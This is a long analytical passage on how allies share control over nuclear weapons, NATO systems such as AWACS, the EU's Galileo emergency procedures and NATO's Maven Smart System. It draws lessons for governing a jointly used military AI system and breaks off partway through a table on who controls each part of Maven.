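Britain had sought a promise of consultation since the Korean War. In December 1950 President Truman assured Prime Minister Attlee that he would not use the bomb without consulting Britain unless the United States was under attack. He refused to put the assurance in writing, and Eisenhower declined to renew it in 1953, according to the National Security Archive (2005). Britain was left with the 1951–52 formula on British bases, which called for a joint decision but did not specify who would make it or how.

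Robert Murphy of the State Department and Sir Patrick Dean, chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, worked out the missing procedure in six weeks. Under their *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958), known as the Murphy–Dean agreement, the two leaders would speak personally before committing nuclear forces in Britain to an attack. The agreement covered Thor missiles, the American strategic bombers in Britain and the RAF bombers that carried American weapons.

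The agreement also gave the leaders more time to decide whether to attack. If radar showed an attack on its way, the American commander could send his alert bombers towards their targets at once, before a Soviet missile destroyed their airfield, but they could not pass a specified line without further orders. Under a British plan from the negotiations, set out in the British Embassy in Washington's *Aide Memoire* (1958), the head of the RAF would tell the prime minister when the British aircraft would reach that line, and the leaders would have until then to talk. This was not possible with Thor, because a ballistic missile cannot stop partway to wait for orders.

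Britain's say was largely limited to its own territory. The Americans kept the right to move their aircraft from Britain to bases elsewhere. When American submarines with Polaris missiles began to use a Scottish loch, Macmillan suggested that any launch within 100 miles of Britain should be a joint decision. Eisenhower would promise this only for British territorial waters. Beyond them, he offered to take "every possible step" to consult Britain and other allies. American officials read the phrase about circumstances as an escape clause that let them retaliate against a sudden attack without waiting for London.

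Jones (2024) notes in *A matter of joint decision* that successive leaders updated and reaffirmed the British-American agreement. Its content stayed secret, partly because Washington did not want other allies to ask for the same. The secrecy led to an odd case in 1965, when the Americans planned to store nuclear depth charges in Britain for Dutch naval aircraft. President Johnson and Prime Minister Harold Wilson agreed that releasing them would need a joint decision by London and Washington. Dutch crews would drop the weapons, but State Department officials wanted to tell the Dutch as little as possible about the conditions for release and nothing about the basic agreement.

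Italy had to bargain harder for control over the American nuclear weapons on its soil. In the 1950s neither Italy nor West Germany had asked when or how the United States might use the weapons it kept in their countries, according to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*. Italy then accepted American Jupiter missiles under a two-key arrangement and asked for a say over every other nuclear weapon in the country. The State Department told its embassy to talk the Italians out of adding this provision to the main agreement, according to a telegram at the National Security Archive. The Americans offered vague wording about NATO procedures, but gave way when the Italians refused it.

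The United States and Italy exchanged the final notes on 13 January 1962, according to the US Embassy in Rome's *Transmitting Documents Constituting Military Atomic Stockpile and "Consent" Agreements*. The decision to use the nuclear weapons would be taken "only in agreement with" both governments. Italy had a formal veto over all the weapons, but it held a second key only for the Jupiter missiles.

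Italy and Turkey soon lost that key, after Kennedy agreed to remove the Jupiter missiles they hosted in a secret deal with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to end the Cuban missile crisis. Burr and Nuti, in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, record a warning from Turkey's defence minister that the removal would hurt confidence in the United States. The hosts had the right to stop a launch, but not to keep the missiles or to be told that Washington was trading them away.

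Canada's agreement shows how much an exception can weaken joint control. Lester Pearson, then leader of the opposition, told Canadians in January 1963 that the Americans might hold the trigger, but Canada would control the "safety catch". As prime minister he insisted on joint authorisation. His military objected because the weapons were meant for shooting down Soviet bombers. The officers argued that joint authorisation might suit an offensive weapon, but crews would use these only when enemy aircraft were already overhead.

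In September 1965 Pearson and Johnson agreed on the procedure. Normally the two leaders would consult and then declare a state of alert, which would allow the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, to use the weapons. In "emergency circumstances" he could use them without asking Canada. *A Nuclear Veto?* (Majnemer, 2025) gives the example of a Soviet attack on North America or on another NATO member, the event for which Canada had accepted the weapons.

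Pearson's safety catch would therefore not have applied in the case where the weapons were most likely to be used. It would still have mattered in a less clear-cut crisis, such as a war in Asia that had not yet reached Canada. Canadian officials had drawn the same line in 1951, when they were willing to forgo consultation if the Soviets attacked North America or a NATO ally, but not if they attacked American forces elsewhere. Canada knowingly chose this form of pre-delegation, defining the emergency in advance and giving up its say only within it.

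In November 1967, West Germany proposed that the United States obtain its consent before any "selective" (limited) use of the nuclear weapons on West German territory. President Johnson and Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger exchanged letters the following September that required only consultation, and they agreed to set up a hot line for it. The agreement gave West Germany no say over all-out nuclear war.

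The Germans themselves had mixed feelings about a veto. If NATO hesitated, Soviet forces would advance and later nuclear strikes would fall deep inside Germany. Michaels cites German officials who feared that "several fingers on the 'safety catch'" would make deterrence less credible. A front-line state could thus have good reasons to want both a voice in the decision and a fast decision.

### What the Nuclear Planning Group decides

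NATO as a whole found it even harder to agree on a rule. In 1963 the strategist Klaus Knorr suggested that a group of five members could decide by majority in wartime whether to fire the missiles of a proposed NATO force. Three non-nuclear states could then have ordered a launch over the objections of the United States and Britain, and neither country was likely to accept that.

What NATO did adopt, at Athens in May 1962, was a set of guidelines on consultation:

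- After a Soviet nuclear attack, the chances to consult would be "extremely limited".
- After a large conventional attack, allies could expect consultation.
- After a smaller or more ambiguous attack that conventional forces could not hold, any decision to use nuclear weapons would follow consultation in the alliance's council.

The guidelines promised more consultation when there was more time for it, but did not require any ally's agreement. In 1966 NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group, where members discuss nuclear policy. During the Cold War its job was to plan in peacetime, not to decide in war. In 1968 the allies agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries most affected, but gave none of them a formal veto. These were the countries the weapons would be launched from or used in, and those that supplied the warheads or the aircraft and missiles.

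Canada and Britain suggested that the allies should have a veto they could use after the US president had released the weapons. American officials objected in 1969 that an enemy could then paralyse NATO by destroying a single channel of consultation. This is a serious objection to any rule that treats silence as refusal. It is weaker against a rule that treats silence as consent after a fixed time, though that rule would tempt the acting state to make sure that nobody answered.

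The exercises showed how the system might have worked. A NATO commander would send every member government a request to use nuclear weapons. The allies would give their views, and the nuclear power concerned would decide. In an exercise in 1975, American officials worried about how long the messages took. Commanders were supposed to send a warning ahead of each request so that governments could start considering it early.

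In a 1968 exercise, one participant saw staff officers working to make their requests sound desperate enough to win approval. In a real war, ministers would have judged a case written by the people asking for permission. An ally that votes on targets drawn up by a shared AI system could have the same problem if another state controls what goes into the request. The exercises revealed less about the ministers themselves, because officers or junior officials nearly always played their roles.

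According to a 2022 NATO factsheet, a nuclear mission needs the explicit approval of the Nuclear Planning Group, as well as authorisation from the US president and the British prime minister. Every NATO member except France belongs to the group, which decides by consensus. On paper, any one of them can therefore block a NATO nuclear mission, a veto that American officials refused to accept in 1969.

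However, a strike that a president ordered as a purely American operation would not count as a "NATO mission", because the president would not be asking NATO to do anything. State B had the same option in the earlier coastal strike example. Some allies would still have a little leverage, because they support NATO's nuclear missions with refuelling, reconnaissance and attacks on air defences. They could withhold this help, but the United States could use its own forces instead. Majnemer concludes that allies without nuclear weapons on their soil have few practical ways to stop such a strike.

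### Ghedi and Aviano

The United States keeps an estimated 100 nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. All of them have coded locks and remain in US custody. Majnemer uses 2023 estimates to compare two air bases in northern Italy and show how much a host country's power depends on who flies the aircraft.

Ghedi holds 10 to 15 bombs for Italian aircraft. The Americans must release the bombs before Italian pilots can fly a mission with them, and the Italian government can stop the mission by ordering its pilots to stay on the ground. Each government therefore has negative control, much as with Thor, though Italy's control lies in its aircraft and crews rather than in a key.

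Aviano holds 20 to 30 bombs. The bombs, their codes, and the aircraft and pilots that would deliver them are all American, and Italy provides the site. If the 1962 agreement is still in force, Italy has the same formal veto here as at Ghedi. To enforce it, the Italian government would have to close its airspace or physically obstruct an ally's nuclear forces. Majnemer considers it unclear whether a host would be willing or able to do this.

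The Americans could also get around a refusal at Ghedi by keeping the bombs there locked up and using those at Aviano, or by flying the bombs out of the country. Italy's stronger veto thus covers the weapons that the United States could most easily do without.

Turkey has a different kind of check because it could keep out the aircraft needed to deliver the bombs. Its base at Incirlik holds 20 to 30 bombs for delivery by American aircraft, but Turkey does not allow the United States to station those aircraft there permanently, so they would have to fly in to collect the bombs in a crisis. Refusing them entry would be much easier than stopping aircraft already on the runway.

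Spain's refusal in the Iran war suggests that the United States sometimes respects a host's refusal even when no physical barrier enforces it. But the United States gave up little by respecting that one, and it might respond differently if it believed that only a nuclear strike could prevent defeat in Europe.

### What a veto costs, and what it costs to do without one

Majnemer mainly argues that credibility and consensus conflict. An enemy may doubt that a nuclear strike would ever happen if many allies can block it, but if none can, the United States may start a nuclear war from an ally's territory against that ally's wishes.

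Some invented numbers help to test this. Suppose Russian planners think there is a 50 per cent chance that, after a certain attack, the president would order a strike from a host's territory, and a 60 per cent chance that the host would agree to such an order. If the host has a working veto, the chance of a strike falls from 50 to 30 per cent (0.5 × 0.6). If the Americans would strike from somewhere else in half of the cases in which the host refused, the chance is 40 per cent (0.5 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5)).

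The veto has lowered both the expected and the actual chance of a nuclear response by 10 percentage points. As long as the planners judge the odds correctly, an ally can't gain restraint without losing some deterrence.

NATO kept its nuclear consultation procedure vague for most of the Cold War, and Majnemer observes that deterrence and unity both held. But the vagueness seems to have had little effect on the Soviets, though governments might hope that it would let allies believe in their veto while the enemy does not. KGB instructions from 1983, quoted by Michaels, correctly described NATO's consultations as a way for members to give their views before the nuclear powers made their own decision. Vagueness mainly spared the allies an argument among themselves, and Michaels thinks it would probably have led to chaos in a war.

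A veto does little harm to deterrence when the host would almost certainly agree to a strike, for example because the enemy has invaded it, or when the Americans can easily strike from elsewhere. In the second case, the veto prevents few strikes, but the host can still keep its own territory out of one, which may matter a great deal if the enemy retaliates against the bases used. People disagree about whether other weapons can fully replace the bombs in Europe. Supporters of the bombs argue that they provide a limited option where a strike with long-range strategic weapons would be disproportionate.

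The harm is greatest when a decision is urgent and the states with a veto face less danger than those that need protection. NATO today fits this description fairly well, since all the nuclear hosts lie away from the front line with Russia, while Poland and the Baltic states are on it. Majnemer cites a survey in which most German and Dutch respondents opposed nuclear use even in response to a Russian nuclear strike. Their governments might decide otherwise in a real war, but an enemy would have some reason to expect them to refuse.

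Lacking a veto harms an alliance most when allies fear their protector will use its weapons recklessly or for its own ends. A country that hosts the weapons can become a target because of a strike it opposed. This fear may also affect allies without nuclear weapons on their soil. Majnemer describes research by Lauren Sukin, who found that South Koreans with more faith in American nuclear promises could be more likely to want their own bomb. A more credible promise can make unwanted nuclear use seem more likely, and a national arsenal offers a way to regain control.

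Europe's doubts about the United States are now severe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) cites the Trump administration's attacks on allies before and after the Iran war and its threat to annex Greenland, a Danish territory. Payne's *German Nuclear Independence From Washington?* (2026) describes suggestions in Germany of a national or European deterrent. Lawfare notes similar debates in Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands, but finds that European allies have not yet concluded that they need to replace the American guarantee completely.

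In *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, Rühle (2026) is more confident. He argues that the guarantee still discourages allies from building their own weapons, whatever its logical problems, and points out that Germany ordered F-35 fighters in 2022 to keep its role in nuclear sharing. That order shows what Germany wanted just after Russia invaded Ukraine, but it is weaker evidence of how Germans feel after the threats to Greenland.

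Much of the German debate is about whether the Americans would come to Europe's defence. A veto would not ease the fear that they would stay out, and could make it worse by letting other allies block the use of nuclear weapons in Germany's defence. A veto would help a host country that feared an American strike from its bases. But where American aircraft and crews are at the base, as at Aviano, the host would still depend largely on the United States to respect its refusal.

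## How do allies decide together on a system they own in common?

The United States owns the bombs at Aviano, whatever say Italy has over them, but NATO also runs a few systems that belong to no single member. The best known is its fleet of AWACS aircraft, converted airliners with a large radar on the roof, which fly from Geilenkirchen in western Germany. Member states paid for the aircraft together, fly them with multinational crews and decide together where to send them, so the fleet is a closer precedent for a jointly owned AI system than any base or bomb. A member can withhold its consent when the allies decide on an operation and again when it decides whether to send its own people.

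### How NATO gets from a crisis to an order

NATO makes all its decisions by consensus. Members do not vote; NATO says they consult until they reach a decision that all of them can accept. The rule applies in the North Atlantic Council, where every member government has a seat, and in all the committees below it. It is a very firm custom, but Traugutt (2016) points out in *Is Consensus Still Necessary Within NATO?* that neither NATO's founding treaty nor any other official NATO document directly requires it.

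Under the "silence procedure", the secretary general circulates a proposal with a deadline, and it passes unless a member objects in time. A government with private doubts can therefore consent by staying silent, without having to vote for the proposal. According to *To Protect the Pledge*, this lets governments save face and makes agreement more likely.

France, Germany and Belgium broke the silence in February 2003, a month before the invasion of Iraq, by sending the secretary general, Lord Robertson, a formal letter of objection before the deadline. The United States had asked NATO to start planning the defence of Turkey against an Iraqi attack, and the three governments feared that agreeing would create a pretext for war, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

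NATO then moved the question to its Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat because it had left NATO's integrated military structure in the 1960s. Germany and Belgium, which did have seats, dropped their objections, and on 19 February the committee authorised AWACS aircraft and Patriot air defence missiles for Turkey. France's veto had depended on which body took the decision. NATO has since abolished the committee, so members can no longer use it to get around an objection.

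A full military operation needs several decisions. The table below shows the sequence, most of which NATO describes. The Supreme Allied Commander in the table is the American general who commands NATO's operations. Rules of engagement, which define when and how forces may use force, also need approval.

| Step | Who acts | Can one member stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the crisis | The Council asks its committees for advice and the commander for a strategy | Yes |
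| Start formal planning | The Council issues an "initiating directive" | Yes |
| Write the concept of operations, then the operation plan | The commander drafts, the members' chiefs of defence endorse, the Council approves | Yes, at either document |
| Start the operation | The Council issues an "execution directive" | Yes |
| Set the rules of engagement | The commander proposes, governments approve | Yes, and again at each later change |
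| Provide forces | Each government decides for itself | Only its own contribution |
| Give orders within the plan and the rules | The commander and his subordinates | No |
| Review the operation, usually twice a year | The chiefs of defence and the Council | It can block a change, but cannot end the operation alone |

Consensus favors the status quo. Before the execution directive is issued, a single ally can block the operation. Once the operation has begun, changing or ending it requires a new consensus, so an ally that regrets its consent has to persuade all the others. An ally would do better to insist on an end date at the start, when it can still refuse the whole plan.

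The same would be true of a shared AI system. If all the allies had to agree before anyone switched it on for a war, any one of them could prevent its use. If the system were already running, as NATO's version of Maven is, and they all had to agree before anyone restricted it, any one of them could block the restriction.

### What happened when German crews stayed away

Governments have delegated wide powers over the AWACS fleet to the Supreme Allied Commander, who can move the aircraft and, with the Council's consent, send them outside NATO territory. In 2013 the fleet had 17 aircraft and personnel from 15 countries, with Germans in about a third of the posts, according to Brose (2013), in *Parlamentsarmee und Bündnisfähigkeit*. Brose, who had just stepped down as deputy head of Germany's mission to NATO, concluded that the fleet could not sustain operations without the Germans. Germany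 therefore had a practical veto over long deployments, although it owned only a share of the aircraft.

AWACS aircraft carry no weapons. Their radar covers a radius of 400 to 450 kilometres from their usual height of ten kilometres, and the crew can direct fighters towards a target. The crew does much the same work as a shared AI system would, finding objects and reporting their positions.

Germany kept all its personnel in the crews in 2003, when NATO sent four of the aircraft to Konya in Turkey. The aircraft flew 105 missions between 26 February and 17 April, all with Germans on board. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder called the flights routine and refused to ask the Bundestag, the German parliament, for approval. The Free Democrats, then in opposition, wanted a vote because the crews could end up directing air combat. They lost a motion in the Bundestag by 303 votes to 274 and asked the Federal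 Constitutional Court to intervene.

They first sought an order that would have let the Germans keep flying only if the Bundestag agreed. The government replied that the aircraft could no longer carry out their mission if so many crew members left. The Federal Constitutional Court (2003) refused the order on 25 March, after weighing the harm to parliament's rights against the harm to the government's freedom to act in a crisis.

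Five years later the Free Democrats won the main case. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* (2008) held that the government had violated the Bundestag's rights. Parliament must approve a deployment if the circumstances give a "concrete expectation" that German soldiers will be involved in armed conflict, and courts can review that question in full. The ruling came too late to affect the fleet's 2003 flights, but it meant that any future German government would need parliament's approval before letting its crews fly near a war.

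In a passage that Brose quotes, the court also counted as involved anyone who, in an armed conflict, supplies information that matters for the use of weapons or carries out reconnaissance that directly guides an armed operation. Such a person need not carry a weapon. An analyst who runs a targeting model from a desk could easily fit that description.

German practice nevertheless exempts soldiers serving in NATO's permanent headquarters. Brose knew of no country that had withdrawn its staff from those headquarters over a particular operation. In 2015, a parliamentary commission proposed writing the exemption into law, except for soldiers who are in a conflict zone or who directly operate weapons used there (Deutscher Bundestag, *Abschlussbericht der Kommission*, 2015). A German officer who uses a shared AI system at a permanent headquarters to pick out targets would fall under both the court's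 description and the exemption. Settling whether the Bundestag has to vote would take a new law or another court case.

Germany kept its crews away twice within three months in 2011. In January, NATO wanted to fly AWACS aircraft over Afghanistan, but the German government left the flights out of its new Afghanistan mandate because the allies were about to reduce their forces there and it did not want to signal an increase. NATO began the flights without Germans. If Brose was right about the fleet's endurance, NATO could not have continued them for long.

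The second refusal concerned Libya. Germany abstained in the UN Security Council vote on the use of force. It did not block the NATO operation, which needed every member's consent, but it took no part in the fighting. On 23 March, Germany withdrew 60 to 70 crew members from AWACS flights over the Mediterranean, along with four ships (SAnews' *Germany withdraws from NATO operations* (2011)).

Two days later the foreign minister told the Bundestag that the fleet's aircraft could not fly off Libya without German personnel, so allied crew members would come from Afghanistan to replace the Germans (Westerwelle (2011), in *Speech by Foreign Minister Guido Westerwelle to the German Bundestag*). Germans would take over in Afghanistan, a job the government had turned down in January. On the day of the speech, the Bundestag voted 407 to 113 to send up to 300 airmen there, as DW's *Troop boost* (2011)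 reported.

The exchange worked, in that Germany's withdrawal did not ground the fleet. NATO's AWACS aircraft flew nearly 250 missions and more than 2,100 hours in the Libya operation between late March and late October, according to the NATO E-3A Component's *Component receives pennant for Operation Unified Protector* (2014), or slightly more than one flight a day, averaging about eight and a half hours each. The unit published the figures to mark an award, and they do not show how much more it could have flown with its German crews.

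It might have done if Germany had also stayed out of Afghanistan. NATO would then have had to cover two operations with the remaining two-thirds of its personnel. Germany weakened its practical veto on purpose, because it objected to fighting in Libya but did not want to stop its allies from doing so.

The allies were still annoyed. Brose, who thought their complaints justified, proposed that German law should guarantee crews for AWACS in every case, while the Bundestag kept its right to recall them. He also noted that the Bundestag had approved more than 70 deployment requests since 2005, refused none, and decided the urgent ones within days. Parliament had not been the obstacle in 2011, since both refusals came from the government. A law probably could not stop a future government that was determined to refuse.

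The 2015 commission kept the Bundestag's vote. It wanted the government to report every year on capabilities like AWACS, whose national parts cannot be separated without damaging the whole, so that members of parliament would know how much the allies depended on Germany. It aimed to assure allies that Germany would take part in missions it had agreed to. This assurance would have been political, with no legal force, and would not have covered missions like the one over Libya, in which Germany had agreed only to let others fight.

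Withdrawing its people would give an ally much less power over a shared AI system than over a shared aircraft fleet. An aircraft needs a full crew on every flight, so a country that provides a third of the crew members has a lot of power over the fleet. If a third of a program's users log off, it still runs just as well for the rest. To have similar power over software, a state would have to supply something the software needs every day, such as live data or the few specialists who keep it running.

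### National caveats and borrowed cyber weapons

Germany's refusal over Libya was total, but governments more often send forces and limit what they may do. NATO calls such a limit a *national caveat*. In Afghanistan, some allies restricted where their troops could go and which weapons they could use. Tidey writes in *What are NATO's national caveats and why do they hinder rapid response?* that other allies required their senior officer to ask their government before joining any new operation.

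NATO members argued about caveats again in the autumn of 2025, after drones and aircraft entered the airspace of several eastern and northern members. One country might let its pilots shoot down an object based on a radar reading, while another wanted a pilot to see it first. Rutte, the secretary general, said that caveats were "holding us back", and the American ambassador complained that they made it harder for the Supreme Allied Commander to respond immediately. But NATO officials said that caveats had caused no problem in September, when nearly 20 drones crossed into Poland and allied fighters shot some of them down.

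NATO leaders had already tried to reduce caveats at a summit in 2006, with little result. Rafael Loss of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Tidey that governments keep them because they concern citizens "either dying or killing in the name of NATO". He saw a better chance of progress on air defence in the east, where the danger is closer, but thought it far-fetched that caveats would disappear.

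A caveat lets a government consent to an operation without consenting to everything in it, which makes consensus easier to reach. The commander has to know every country's limits and plan around them. Software could help, for example by listing only aircraft whose governments allow the strike. But a caveat binds only the forces of the country that imposed it. If Germany forbids its own aircraft to bomb a bridge, another ally may still bomb it, possibly with coordinates from the shared radar aircraft.

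Governments control offensive cyber operations even more tightly. At their Brussels summit in 2018, the allies agreed that NATO operations could use cyber effects that members provide voluntarily. A NATO commander might ask for an enemy air defence network to be out of action at a certain hour. A member able to do this decides whether to help. If it agrees, its own specialists carry out the attack with their own tools, which they do not hand over to NATO.

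States are reluctant to show their cyber weapons even to allies, because such a weapon often depends on a flaw in the enemy's software that the enemy can repair as soon as it learns of it. A state that supplies a cyber attack for an allied operation has both a formal and a practical veto over that attack. The other allies have agreed to the operation as a whole, but they may know very little about the particular attack and have no means of stopping it.

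Allies could share AI in the same way, with the supplier keeping its model at home and sending a NATO commander only the results. The other allies would then have to trust results they could not check.

### The EU's emergency rule for Galileo

The European Union has a written rule for a shared system whose owners may have no time to meet. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the security of systems and services* (2021) covers the EU's space programme, including Galileo, Europe's counterpart to GPS. It applies when the use of a system threatens the security of the EU or one of its members, or when somebody threatens the system itself.

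Suppose that a hostile army is guiding its missiles with Galileo's open signal, which anyone with a receiver can use. The procedure would then run as follows:

1. Whoever learns of the threat, for example a member state or the EU's space agency, tells the High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, who informs the Council at once. This Council consists of ministers from all the member states.
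2. The High Representative proposes instructions to the agency, together with an assessment of their effects.
3. The Council decides unanimously.
4. If there is no time for that, the High Representative may issue provisional instructions alone, and must immediately inform the Council and the European Commission.
5. The Council confirms, changes or revokes the instructions as soon as possible. If it does none of these, they expire after four weeks.

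According to the decision, some cases may leave only a few hours to act. Officials can therefore prepare instructions in advance for the member states' ambassadors to approve, and they must rehearse the procedure every year. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2023/598* (2023) extended the rule to the EU's planned secure communications satellites.

The four-week limit prevents an emergency measure from becoming permanent just because the members cannot agree to end it. Revoking an instruction early presumably takes unanimity, the normal rule in EU foreign policy, so a single government could not overrule the High Representative on the first day. But it could refuse to confirm the instruction, which would then lapse after four weeks. The decision does not specify whether the High Representative could then issue the same instruction again.

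Temporary authority of this kind suits reversible actions. The agency can restore a signal it has degraded. Canada's emergency exception of 1965 let a commander use nuclear weapons without asking Ottawa, and no time limit could have undone their use. For a shared AI system, a similar rule could let one official restrict the software, or cut off a user who seemed to be misusing it, until governments could meet. It would be much less suitable for approving strikes.

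The EU's rule also has an advantage that NATO's arrangements for AWACS lack. An EU agency operates Galileo on orders from the Council or the High Representative, so those with the formal right to decide can also act without any member having to supply a crew. This advantage is weaker in other parts of the space programme, such as the tracking of objects in orbit, where the decision itself requires officials to take account of members' authority over their own sensors.

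### Approving targets one by one over Kosovo

NATO governments tried to make much more detailed decisions together in 1999, when they took part in approving individual targets during the air campaign that forced Yugoslav troops out of Kosovo. The alliance had expected about two days of bombing and had approved only about 50 targets beforehand. The campaign lasted 78 days, so members had to approve most targets while it was under way.

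NATO governments wanted to review targets in the Kosovo air war because they feared civilian casualties and the loss of public support that would follow. Proposals for fixed targets, such as bridges and power stations, went up through several levels of command, and often on to the American president and defense secretary, the North Atlantic Council and some individual allies. *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, found that the review often added two weeks. The commanding general approved 778 fixed targets, but 495 of them (64 per cent) also needed approval from someone above him. More than 150 were still waiting for it when the war ended.

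The delays also changed how the air forces fought. Planners would submit several targets at one oil refinery, for instance, and receive approval for only some, so the strike did not shut it down. Officials cancelled some targets after approving them, and aircraft already on their way turned back. Approvals came too irregularly for planners to follow American doctrine, which recommended hitting many related targets at once.

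Some senior American officials told the GAO that the campaign had lasted two or three times as long as it would have without these political limits. Others thought that the gradual approach had caused more damage to Yugoslavia and greater risk to allied pilots. These were the opinions of American participants, who were comparing the real war with an untried plan. Their complaints also covered several limits besides target approval, such as the decision to rule out ground troops. Some of the delay also arose in Washington rather than among the allies.

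But the GAO also reported that all 19 members stayed united until the end, "perhaps because of" the departures from doctrine that the officers disliked. Some senior officials doubted that the bombing would have started if every ally had known it would last almost three months. RAND's *Operation Allied Force* similarly concludes that alliance politics both made the campaign possible and slowed it down. The United States provided 700 of the 1,055 aircraft and could have done most of the bombing alone, but it would have lost the political support of an alliance acting together.

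If governments and senior headquarters had handled all 495 targets during the 78 days, they would have dealt with about six a day. That is less than a hundredth of the American rate on the first day of the Iran war, though governments could approve many targets before a war begins.

NATO partly solved this problem during the campaign by letting the commanding general approve mobile targets, and fixed targets where planners expected fewer than 20 civilian casualties. Riskier fixed targets still needed approval from a higher level. Governments could therefore spend their limited time on the strikes most likely to divide them.

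A rule like this depends on the casualty estimate. If the estimate is 19, the general decides, and if it is 21, the target goes to his superiors and perhaps to allied capitals. Staff who want quick approval have a reason to prefer the lower figure. If a shared AI system produced the estimates, whoever set its assumptions about blast damage, or about how many people are at home at night, would also determine which strikes other governments could review. Allies that agreed to such a threshold would need a say in how the software calculated the estimates and some way to check them against actual casualties.

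### Missile defence and advance permission

Even a fast process for approving targets is too slow against an incoming missile, because thirty-two governments cannot confer in the few minutes available. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile fired at 45 degrees over a distance *R* is in the air for √(2*R*/*g*) seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For 600 kilometres, this is 350 seconds, or just under six minutes. Some of that time passes before a radar has a reliable track, and the interceptor also needs time to reach the missile.

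Allies have to decide beforehand what the crews of a shared system may shoot at. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set out the rules of engagement for NATO's 2003 deployment to Turkey in a judgment that shows how the alliance does this. The forces arrived under peacetime rules, which allowed them to warn aircraft that attacked NATO planes and to "ride off" intruders by using one aircraft to push another off course. When the Defence Planning Committee approved the deployment on 19 February, it provided for the Supreme Allied Commander to ask for stronger rules if the situation got worse.

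He asked on 18 March. The committee approved five additional rules the next day, and they took effect on 20 March, the day the invasion of Iraq began. The rules allowed NATO's forces to use minimum force to defend Turkey's people and territory, and to attack any aircraft that showed recognisably hostile intent. Governments had taken one day to decide about a whole class of future shots, and a crew could then have fired within minutes without asking any of them. No Iraqi aircraft or missile entered Turkish airspace during the war, so nobody had to apply the new rules.

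Pre-delegation was acceptable here partly because the rules were defensive and confined to one place. Every ally could picture what it was agreeing to, since any attack would have to come to the defenders. Similar advance permission for air strikes covers far more, because the commander chooses when and where to look for targets.

Governments kept several kinds of control after giving up the decision to fire. They had decided where the Patriots and the AWACS radar aircraft would go. The AWACS aircraft were not authorized to do anything that affected Iraqi territory or to support the forces fighting in Iraq. Any further change to the rules would have needed another consensus. Germany also announced several times that it would take its soldiers off the AWACS aircraft if Turkey became a party to the war. This was a practical veto, and because Germany stated the condition publicly, Turkey and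 the other allies had time to consider the consequences.

Parliaments, too, have to act early if they want a say. The German court found that an expectation of armed conflict was enough to require a Bundestag vote, so the vote was due while the aircraft were still monitoring a quiet border. If a parliament waits until its soldiers or software are helping to fight, the important choices will usually have been written into the rules already.

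Political control of this kind cannot correct a mistake about a single shot. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery, which was not part of NATO's deployment, had classified the aircraft as a missile. Britain could have influenced the rules, identification procedures and flight routes before the war, but once the battery had classified the aircraft, no one in London had time to object.

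## Who controls the AI system at NATO's military headquarters?

In 2025 NATO bought an AI system, the Maven Smart System NATO, which is a version of Palantir's Maven for the alliance's own headquarters. The 32 members share one system, but it is harder to tell who controls it than who controls the AWACS aircraft NATO bought decades ago. Its data comes from many countries, its software from Palantir, an American company, and its AI models from other companies, while NATO runs the servers.

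### What NATO bought

The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which supplies the alliance's IT, bought the system. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the agency completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, six months after setting out what it needed, making it one of the fastest procurements in NATO's history. The user is Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs NATO's military operations from its headquarters, SHAPE, near Mons in Belgium.

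NATO first tried the system in an exercise in May 2025. Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs SHAPE's Task Force Maven, expected a second exercise that year to be the first real test (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025). The system reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, meaning it met all of the command's requirements. NATO's Security Accreditation Board separately cleared it for the classified network, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026).

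By March 2026 the system was running at SHAPE and at a second headquarters in Brunssum, the Netherlands. A third, in Norfolk, Virginia, was due to receive it in April or May, according to *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System by end of May* (Rozouvan, 2026). NATO plans to install it in all its operational headquarters. The deputy commander at Norfolk told Rozouvan that NATO was still "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

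Like the American Maven, NATO's version brings intelligence together and supports targeting and planning. In *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research*, Gustave, the chief data officer at SHAPE, describes two of its uses there. In one, a language model reads intelligence reports, picks out people, places and equipment, and links them into a picture of the enemy's forces for wargames. In the other, AI cleans up the data that 32 countries send about their own forces, so that a commander can see whether enough units are ready to carry out his plan.

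The platform can run models from different makers. Gustave lists two already in use, Mistral Small from France and Llama from the American company Meta. Both makers publish the weights of these models, so NATO can keep its own working copies.

NATO's Maven is separate from the Pentagon's. American commands around the world were already using their own version heavily when NATO bought its system, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). Heise online's *Palantir* reports that the Pentagon has since made Maven its standard system. If a member blocked the use of NATO's Maven in a war, American forces could therefore still use their own, along with any data that allies had given Washington directly.

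### Who controls each part

In SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, David insists that NATO has "full sovereignty" over its system. He says NATO owns all its data, controls every software update and keeps everything on its own servers in its own data centre. Fiona Bradley of Palantir told the magazine that NATO also owns the software and that NATO personnel operate it.

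Owning a system does not guarantee full control over it, because the owner may need things that someone else supplies. The table combines these claims with Gustave's description of the system.

| Part | Who controls it, as far as is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Data from member states | Each state chooses what to supply and may attach conditions. NATO staff turn the conditions into rules in the software. |
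| Data from companies | The companies that sell it, such as Janes (military reference data) and Dataminr (alerts about breaking events) |
| Servers | NATO |
| Software updates | Palantir writes them, and NATO decides whether to install them |
| AI models | NATO runs its copies, and the makers decide what to release next |
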